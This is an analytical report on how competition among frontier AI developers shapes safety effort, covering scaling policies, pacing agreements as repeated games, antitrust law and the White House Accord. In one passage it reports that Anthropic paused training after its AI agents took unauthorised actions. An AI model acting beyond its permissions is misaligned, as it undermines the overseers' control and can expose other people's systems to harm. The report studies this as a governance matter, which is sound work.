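Anthropic made the largest change. Its earlier policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. The rewritten version, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment but did not lower any existing safeguard, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic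 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that can replace the company's researchers or that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. It makes three commitments that depend on competitors.

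- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match or exceed their safeguards.
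- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in many of the racing models. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report behind the decision. The Trust's members have no financial stake and can elect most of the directors.

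The second commitment is less likely to apply when there are more competitors. If each competitor independently had a 70% chance of being able to show that its model is safe, the commitment would apply 70% of the time with one competitor and 24% of the time with four. The first commitment also becomes less likely to apply, because Anthropic would have to be well ahead of more companies.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another developer has released one first. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The previous version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, so the change was less abrupt than it looked.

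Anthropic's explanation is direct evidence that its managers think about rivals, but it doesn't prove that rivals caused the change. A company that wanted to keep going anyway would also find competition a convenient reason. By Menlo's figures, business API sales became more concentrated between 2025 and 2026, with Anthropic in the lead. If concentration alone relieved competitive pressure, Anthropic's old promise should have become easier to keep.

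### Slowing down only with the industry

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation needed, according to Quartz (2026). It wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Its October registration statement follows the same reasoning, and Mowshowitz reads it as making any slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry doing the same.

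*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's case ignores many possible effects of a pause, and describes the company's Mythos model as a wake-up call. If one company's actions can change what governments and rivals do, considering only which rivals would overtake it understates the value of pausing. Gan's model includes such responses from rivals but not from governments.

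According to the filing, a team also tests each model for abilities that would help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether that authority would last if the company missed a revenue target. Outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's filing, so they could accept a delay that other investors disliked.

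Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic could afford such a delay, because its contracts require payments of about $17 billion over 90 days, roughly 13% of the cash it held in June 2026, and its existing models would keep earning revenue. Losing customers and research time to competitors would do it more harm than the payments.

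On 10 November, two weeks after the first filing, Anthropic amended it to say that the company had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two judgments are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Still, a company close to having a highly capable model is also close to the cases in which its policy may require a delay.

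*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wants legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and says Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards following such rules. This position is somewhat stronger than waiting for the industry, but the steps are not a commitment because Anthropic can reverse them.

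### Measures of safety effort

No frontier developer regularly publishes the share of its staff or computing that goes to safety. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible for this work never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Anthropic's accounts list computing as a single item, and the 5% share for safety research in Gan's model is an assumption.

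OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving testers of its newest models only days, down from months, and that competition was one reason. This is the most direct account of the effect that the racing models predict, but it relies on unnamed people at one company, and the tests changed over those two years.

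Shorter testing is not necessarily worse testing. Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways around its protections against biological weapons. After comparing the system's results with those of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such flaws, the company judged that it had met its goal of at least matching hundreds of participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates this to 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Outsiders can use dated goals like this one to check progress, but the goals do not show how much was spent, and the company chooses which ones to set.

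The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five others, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, a D or D−. No company scored above a D on planning for existential risk. The top three were also the main sellers of API access to businesses, but this is weak evidence that market power funds safety work, because Meta earned far more profit than Anthropic or OpenAI and still got a D. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so it partly measures openness.

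Access for outside evaluators is the biggest recent improvement in the evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed a month later with agreements covering METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

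METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to that information, outsiders would have had little basis for disagreeing with Anthropic.

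| Measure | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for safety | OpenAI's 2023 promise | Actual use, by year and purpose |
| Safety staff | Occasional statements by companies | A common definition and regular counts |
| Testing time | Release dates, press reports | When training ended and each test began |
| Safety goals | Anthropic's dated roadmap | The budget for each goal |
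| Outside review | Evaluators' reports | Redacted evidence and refused requests |

Amodei's account of hiring suggests that competition might improve these measures. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If developers compete for staff who care about safety, more employers could mean more pressure to be careful. OpenAI's move on evaluator access a month after Anthropic's fits this account, but the White House accord had also encouraged such access, so government pressure could explain both decisions.

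### Safety choices that cost money

Giving up a commercial advantage for safety is better evidence of a developer's priorities than a promise, provided that the loss is real and that neither customers nor the law would have forced the same decision. Anthropic first made such a choice when it was small. It trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. No law or customer required this, so the founders' values are the best explanation. ChatGPT became a hit that November, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. Because Anthropic held Claude back before there was a race, that decision is weaker evidence of what it would do during one.

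In 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing (*The State of AI*). Withholding a leading model from most customers is expensive, and by November the company had found a cheaper way to limit misuse. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but anyone can buy Fable, which has stronger safeguards, while security and biomedical organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic now loses only sales to customers who need the restricted abilities but don't qualify.

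Safeguards can still reduce ordinary sales. Mowshowitz mentions problems with how long Fable keeps customers' data when he discusses Anthropic's weak third quarter. In spring, the company had finished studying how changes to data retention could strengthen its safeguards. If it kept data longer to catch misuse, as seems likely, it accepted a burden on honest customers.

Another restriction was a legal requirement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The revenue lost as a result is not evidence that Anthropic is willing to pay for safety.

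Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The choice is notable because Chinese open-weight developers are often treated as the least restrained competitors.

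The choice probably cost Moonshot little money, since most buyers don't need a model that attacks computers. The company may also have wanted to avoid bans abroad while American agencies were examining Chinese models. The choice still makes sense as a safety measure for a model that Moonshot can't withdraw.

Developers have also paused work over safety concerns. Anthropic paused some training and evaluations around the start of September 2026, after noticing unauthorised actions by its AI agents, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). OpenAI had paused work in August after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks. Neither company waited for an industry-wide rule. But an agent that breaks into other people's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and new regulation, so each company had a selfish reason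 to stop, and the pauses don't show what either would do about a danger that fell mainly on others.

Anthropic's IPO gives a rough idea of how much investors worry about such dangers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticising the company's risk-taking the day before its shares began trading. The IPO was still the largest on record. Investors may have thought the warnings were wrong, or expected others to bear most of the losses.

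### Designing a test

To measure the effect of competition, a researcher needs an event that puts more pressure on some developers than on others, and a measure of safety effort before and after it. A simple equation for testing time is

T = a + b + δ × E × P + error

T is the number of days a developer tests a model, a is that developer's usual testing time, and b captures changes that affect every developer at once, such as better testing software. E is 1 for developers exposed to the new competition and 0 for others, P is 1 after the event and 0 before, and δ is the effect of the new competition on testing time.

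Suppose developers exposed to a rival's release cut testing from 30 days to 20 afterward, while other developers cut it from 28 to 24. A difference-in-differences design subtracts the comparison group's change (−4 days) from the exposed group's change (−10 days), so the estimated effect of the release, δ, is −6 days. This estimate is valid only if testing time in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release.

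Frontier developers probably don't meet that condition, because they all watch one another. If the rival's release also caused the comparison group's 4-day cut, the real effect on exposed developers was 10 days, and the method would capture only 6. Comparing products within one company has a similar problem. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's parameters in July 2026 probably put more pressure on OpenAI's cheap models than on its best ones, but the same staff may test both.

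Other events have different flaws. Rivals could tell from Meta's hiring, long in advance, that it would return to the frontier in October 2026, so they could have reacted before the launch. The Commerce Department's order weakened Anthropic in foreign markets, which might have let rivals spend longer testing, but rivals also learned from it that the government was watching. The clearest evidence would come from a delay at one developer for a reason unrelated to safety, such as late chip deliveries or a missing power connection. If its rivals then tested for longer, the reduced pressure would be the most likely cause.

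Even a clean event would give weak statistical evidence. A common check is to treat other developers as the exposed ones and see how often the estimate is as large. With seven developers, two of them exposed, there are 21 possible pairs, so even if the real pair showed the largest fall, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 21, or 4.8%. With only one exposed developer it would be 1 in 7, or 14%, however large the fall. Combining several events would help, but they would involve the same few companies.

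Developers would also have to agree on what counts as safety work. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 10 test for dangerous abilities and 20 train the model to follow instructions and admit mistakes. Customers pay for the training work, and it may also reduce the risk of losing control of the model. The company could report its safety share as 10% or 30%. If competition led it to move five people from testing to training, the 30% figure would stay the same, even though the number of people testing for dangerous abilities, which protects outsiders, had fallen by half.

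Embedded evaluators could collect better data without publishing companies' secrets. They could record when training ended, when each test began, which tests the developer planned, which it dropped, and whether a manager gave a rival's launch as the reason for a change. They could release averages after a delay.

Anthropic's policy could produce more direct evidence that competition affects its decisions. If the company justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, the policy requires it to explain in its risk report how its safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected the decision. Such a report would be a dated admission that competition had influenced a particular choice, and evaluators with access to earlier drafts could check whether the company made the comparison before or after the decision.

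## Agreements on safety between competitors

Several developers say they would slow down if their rivals did too. But each would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. Price cartels face the same problem. Economists study it as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times. An agreement holds if the lasting gain from cooperating exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

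### Patience in a price cartel

Suppose N companies sell identical models and agree to charge the monopoly price. Together they earn M a year, so each earns M/N. A company that secretly charges a little less takes every customer and earns M that year. A year later the others find out, all N companies cut their prices to marginal cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ be today's value of a dollar received in a year.

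- A company that keeps the agreement earns M/N every year, which is worth (M/N) / (1 − δ) today.
- A company that breaks it earns M once.

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (N − 1) / N

To sustain the agreement, two companies need a discount factor (δ, the present value of a dollar of profit received one period later) of at least 0.50, three need 0.67 and six need 0.83. At an annual interest rate of 20%, δ over one year is 1/1.2, or 0.83, so six companies could only just sustain the agreement if cheating took a year to discover. Three companies could tolerate a delay of 2.2 years and two a delay of 3.8 years. List prices for AI models are public, so rivals would notice a price cut within days. Secret discounts for large customers would be harder to spot.

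The formula shows when an agreement can last, but companies may still fail to reach one. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested this in 2004 with laboratory markets of two to five sellers. Two sellers sometimes colluded, three usually competed, and four or five never colluded.

### When one defection can win for good

The threat of a price war deters cheating in a cartel because it would end the cheater's gain. But in an AI race, a developer that secretly speeds up may be too far ahead for its rivals to punish by the time they find out.

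Let the industry's future profits be worth 1 in today's money if N equal developers all keep an agreement to slow down, and R if they race. R is below 1 because racing costs more and may end in disaster. A developer that breaks the agreement has a chance q of winning for good, which is worth W. Otherwise, its rivals notice in time and everyone races. Keeping the agreement pays when

1/N ≥ qW + (1 − q) × R/N

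which rearranges to

q ≤ (1 − R) / (NW − R)

The table uses invented values of 0.5 for R and 0.8 for W, on the assumption that a secret dash has a 20% chance of ending in disaster.

| Developers | Patience (δ) that a price cartel needs | Highest chance of winning for good that a pacing agreement survives | Chance of disaster needed if a dash always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 45% | 50% |
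| 3 | 0.67 | 26% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 12% | 83% |

The last column covers the extreme case in which a developer that breaks the agreement always wins. It then gets everything unless its rush ends in disaster, so only the risk of disaster can deter it. For the agreement to hold, the chance of disaster must be at least (N − 1)/N, the same fraction as in the price cartel.

Patience also does less to sustain safety agreements than price cartels. A patient company avoids cheating on a cartel because a year of extra profit isn't worth the permanent loss that follows. Winning a race brings a permanent gain, which a patient developer values just as highly as the loss. Patience does favour pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there neither firm can win permanently, because the one that falls behind still earns money and can catch up.

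Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed and keeps it, so none can punish a rival that breaks its pledge. The result is therefore reasonable for a pledge that nobody monitors but too pessimistic for developers that watch one another closely.

Fudenberg and Koh found that when risks are moderate, expectations determine whether companies race or pace themselves. At those risk levels, public statements by chief executives might be enough to make companies slow down.

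### Detecting a secret dash

A developer gains more from cheating the longer it can hide it. Competitors can see each other's prices but not each other's training runs. At the illustrative chip prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a developer could hide it among its ordinary work. Outsiders would learn little from counting the developer's chips or measuring its electricity use, so inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing.

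It is uncertain how much a developer would gain by secretly breaking an agreement for a few months. In Gan's contest model, a three-month lead over two tied rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 38%. If the gain is that small, quarterly inspections might be frequent enough. But if AI speeds up AI research so much that leads grow by themselves, a three-month lead could be decisive, and inspectors would have to be on site all the time.

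### Unequal developers and outsiders

A company with a small share has less to lose from breaking an agreement. In the price cartel, a company with a share s of the profit needs a discount factor δ of at least 1 − s. If profit shares matched Menlo's figures for business API spending, Anthropic would need a δ of at least 0.45, OpenAI 0.69 and Google 0.91.

With the same shares and the invented values above, Anthropic would keep a pacing agreement unless cheating gave it more than a 52% chance of winning permanently. The limit would be 24% for OpenAI and 6% for Google. The leader also has the best chance of winning permanently, so either the leader or the company with the smallest share could break the agreement. Google's share of API sales understates what it has at stake, since it earns most of its money elsewhere.

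An agreement that slows all developers equally also preserves their ranking, so a developer in third place has little reason to join. Fudenberg and Koh describe a kind of pacing in which the leader waits for its rival. This is more attractive to the follower, but the leader has to give up its lead.

Developers outside the agreement weaken it further. If the members slow to half speed, an outsider four months behind that continues at full speed catches up after eight months. If the members slow only to 80%, it needs 20 months. In practice, catching up would probably take longer, because outsiders learn partly by copying the leaders and would have less to copy.

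If competition from outsiders cut the agreement's value to its members from 1 to 0.7, three developers would keep it only while the chance of winning permanently by cheating stayed below about 11%, down from 26%. Members could protect themselves with an escape clause that ends the agreement when an outsider gets close, like the competitor clauses in developers' own policies, but the outsider's progress would then restart the race.

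The most important developers outside an American agreement are Chinese. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' parameters, so other companies could build on those models even if both developers later joined. An agreement among American developers could provide extra time roughly in proportion to the American lead, but a long slowdown would need Chinese participation or a limit on the chips that Chinese developers can get.

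### When joint research raises effort

Competitors can also agree to do research together, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin worked out when such cooperation increases research. In their model, two companies first choose how much to spend on cutting their costs, then compete by choosing how much to sell. Because knowledge leaks, research that cuts one company's cost by $1 also cuts its rival's cost by β dollars, where β, the spillover, is between 0 and 1.

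When a company's research also lowers its rival's cost, the rival gains from the lower cost but loses from facing a cheaper competitor. In the model, these two effects on the rival's profit are proportional to 2β and −1, where β measures the spillover, so the research helps the rival only if β is above one half. A company that decides alone ignores the effect on its rival. Companies that choose their research together do more of it if β is above one half, because each counts the benefit to the other, and less if β is below one half, because each stops trying to take the other's customers.

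If G is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the initial unit cost, and K measures how expensive research is, each company's cost reduction from its own research is

Alone: (2 − β)G / (K − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Together: (1 + β)G / (K − (1 + β)²)

The table continues the example in which nobody pays more than $16 per million tokens and computing costs $4, so G is 12. K is 18. The first number in each cell is the cost reduction from each company's own research, in dollars per million tokens, and the second is the price customers pay.

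| Spillover (β) | Research chosen separately | Research chosen together, sales separately | Research and sales chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.36, price $6.91 | 0.87, price $7.30 | 0.99, price $9.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.91, price $6.91 | 1.46, price $6.24 | 1.69, price $8.48 |

When spillovers are high, companies that cooperate on research do 61% more of it, and the price falls. If they also coordinated their sales, they would do even more research, but customers would pay $8.48 instead of $6.24. This is the economic case for letting competitors cooperate on research but not on prices.

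Safety research probably has large spillovers, since every developer can use the resulting methods. A company also loses few customers when a rival gets better at protecting third parties. Joint safety research should therefore raise total effort. Capability methods are more secret, so the same theory predicts that joint capability research would slow progress. Economists would normally object to slower progress, but supporters of pacing AI development want it.

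Companies can also use cooperation to hold safety back. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel.

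### Why fewer companies make both kinds of agreement easier

Agreements are easier to monitor among fewer companies, because two companies have only one relationship to watch, while three have three and six have 15. Each company also gains less by cheating when its share under the agreement is larger. Both advantages apply equally to agreements on safety and on prices, so a market with two or three developers would make either kind easier.

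One agreement can also help sustain the other. Suppose three companies have a δ of 0.6, which is too low to sustain a price cartel, because keeping the cartel is worth 0.83M to each and cheating is worth M. Suppose they also have a safety agreement that would collapse along with the cartel, and that keeping it is worth 0.2M more to each company than breaking it. Cheating on prices is then worth only 0.8M, so the cartel holds. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this kind of link in 1990, for companies that compete in several markets.

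Inspections could also help a cartel. A developer that proves how it uses its chips may reveal how much capacity it has to serve customers, and rivals could use that to predict its prices. An independent inspector that reports only whether each company complied would avoid most of this risk.

A slowdown can also be profitable apart from any safety benefit. In the earlier example, a developer spent $3 billion on training and lost $600 million because its model sold only 400 trillion tokens before being replaced. If every developer agreed to replace models less often, and this one sold 600 trillion tokens as a result, it would earn a profit of $600 million. Companies that cared only about money might therefore propose the same slowdown as companies that feared a disaster.

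### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Customers who prove an injury can collect three times their loss.

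Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and under the rule of reason a defendant can't argue that competition itself is harmful. The Court noted that almost any product can be dangerous, so an exception for safety would have no clear limit.

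The ruling still leaves room for cooperation that helps competition. Buyers can't easily judge a model's safety, so a common test that lets them compare models gives developers a reason to compete on safety. An agreement not to release better models is much closer to what the engineers did.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects some joint research. Courts judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that applies the same rule to developing technical standards. But the act excludes most restrictions on members' other research, so it probably wouldn't cover an agreement to slow AI development.

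The legal risk therefore rises with how much an agreement does about the race.

| Agreement | Likely legal treatment | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Share findings about dangerous flaws | Rule of reason, low risk | Safer models, same speed |
| Publish results of a common test | Rule of reason, low risk | Rewards safety that buyers value |
| Do safety research together | Rule of reason, limited damages after notification | More safety research, same speed |
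| Release no model that fails a common test | Unclear, depends on how strict the test is | Less to gain from skipping tests |
| Limit capability research by private agreement | High risk, with safety a weak defence | Slower if members comply |
| Obey a limit set by law | Lawful | Slower, and binds companies that would not have joined |

Companies have several ways to lower their risk without an exemption.

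- They can jointly ask the government for a rule, which the Constitution's right to petition generally protects.
- The Department of Justice can issue a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue a similar advisory opinion.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives companies a defence in antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

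A business review letter does not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection but requires a national defence purpose and an administration willing to use it. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

### The call to pace the frontier

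In June 2026, Amodei published an essay on AI policy alongside a legislative proposal by Anthropic on testing frontier models. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter with a similar aim.

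Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown in an essay on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

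Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", and the engineers' case supports this objection. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer also argues that self-serving deals between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI, so the plaintiffs present the suit as being for safety.

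The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove that an agreement exists. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, courts have dismissed complaints that allege only that competitors behaved alike. Executives who praised an essay on the same day may each have been giving their own opinion, and a public request for government help is usually lawful. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption could help the plaintiffs if they find evidence of private talks behind it.

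The plaintiffs would also have to show harm. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after the essay, so they would have difficulty showing that subscribers received worse models than they would have otherwise. News outlets don't appear to have reported any ruling in the case by early December 2026.

### The dispute over an exemption

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption found little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors,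 according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Accounts differ on the scope of the request. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to hold certain conversations, but Law360 reports that companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The waiver would let developers compare test results and work out how to verify a limit, while the exemption would let them set the limit. The case against the exemption is much stronger.

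Supporters of an antitrust exemption can point to the class action that the companies faced within a week of publicly discussing a slowdown. With so many subscribers, triple damages could be enormous, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to avoid even harmless safety meetings. Congress addressed a similar fear in its 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, which included an antitrust exemption limited to that purpose.

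Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One wanted the agencies to answer requests for business review letters promptly. Another wished for more confidence that today's agencies would handle the matter well. A third preferred regulating AI in advance to any loosening of antitrust law, arguing that developers had already shown they would not protect the public on their own.

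One expert in the same survey raised a sharper objection, based on the engineers' case. The expert argued that an agency has no expertise to judge whether an agreement's safety benefits outweigh the lost competition, and that if it approved one on those grounds, other industries could ask it to weigh their own social goals. The expert favoured guidance over legislation because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Congress exempted insurers from much of antitrust law in 1945, for example, and took health insurers out of that exemption only in 2021.

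Another respondent warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. In 1980, for example, the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited new members to attend the meeting and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

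Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), a *Washington Monthly* article that also suggests how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion has some weight because a slowdown could be profitable. Each company could also slow down alone now without breaking any law. The companies' best reply is that slowing alone achieves much less than a common rule, a result that also holds in Gan's model.

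An exemption would be most useful for an agreement between companies to limit capability research, which existing law probably forbids. But a statute that set the limit directly would work better, because it would also bind companies that refused to join. Either would require an act of Congress, unless the Defense Production Act applies. The advantage of an exemption is that Congress would not have to write technical limits that might soon be out of date, but Congress could also avoid this by letting a regulator set and revise the limit.

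### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Some critics make the moat-digging charge about safety rules in general, not only the exemption. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. Trump made almost the opposite complaint, asking why the companies wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule could hurt every developer and still help the leaders if it hurt their smaller rivals more.

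Fixed costs can make a safety agreement a heavier burden for small developers than for large ones. An outside audit costing $50 million a year would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate, but 10% of the revenue of a newcomer earning $500 million a year. European privacy law had a similar effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect in 2018. Websites dropped small suppliers most often, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of that year.

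An audit costs little compared with competing at the frontier. A $50 million audit would add less than 2% to the costs of a newcomer that spends $3 billion on training. Legislators can also exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a certain level of capability or computing power.

Rules on open-weight models could protect incumbents much more. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban publishing its parameters. It might prevent serious misuse, but it would also remove the cheap competitors that hold down the leaders' prices. Limits on the speed of development could also protect incumbents by stopping followers from catching up. A limit that applied only to models above the current frontier would slow the leaders first, so it would be hard to describe as protecting them from competition.

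### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to what Gan describes as four layers of control.

- Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, including the risk of cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
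- An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding". The Accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. It sets no penalties or limits on speed and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

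The Accord could still make models safer. In Gan's model, if audits made safety research 25% more productive, the risk of catastrophe at full speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay would then be worth less to developers, so they would race harder, raising the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 61% and the risk to 66%. In Gan's calculations, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

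The Accord's outside auditors and regular meetings could support a stronger agreement later, since companies would need both to check that everyone was keeping to a limit. However, each auditor's findings go to the audited company's own board, so rivals learn nothing from them. Evaluators that work inside several developers, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI, could tell each developer whether the others were complying without revealing their secrets. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

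Voluntary programmes without penalties have a poor record. American chemical companies launched one called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than non-members. Membership may have let careless companies benefit from the reputation of careful ones.

American nuclear utilities cooperated on safety more successfully. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each reactor. The industry's insurer charges more for plants with poor grades, and the regulator can shut a plant down. The utilities also rarely competed for customers in those years, so a plant that stopped for repairs did not lose business to a rival. A frontier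 developer that paused to fix a safety problem would lose business, and no insurer or regulator enforces the Accord.
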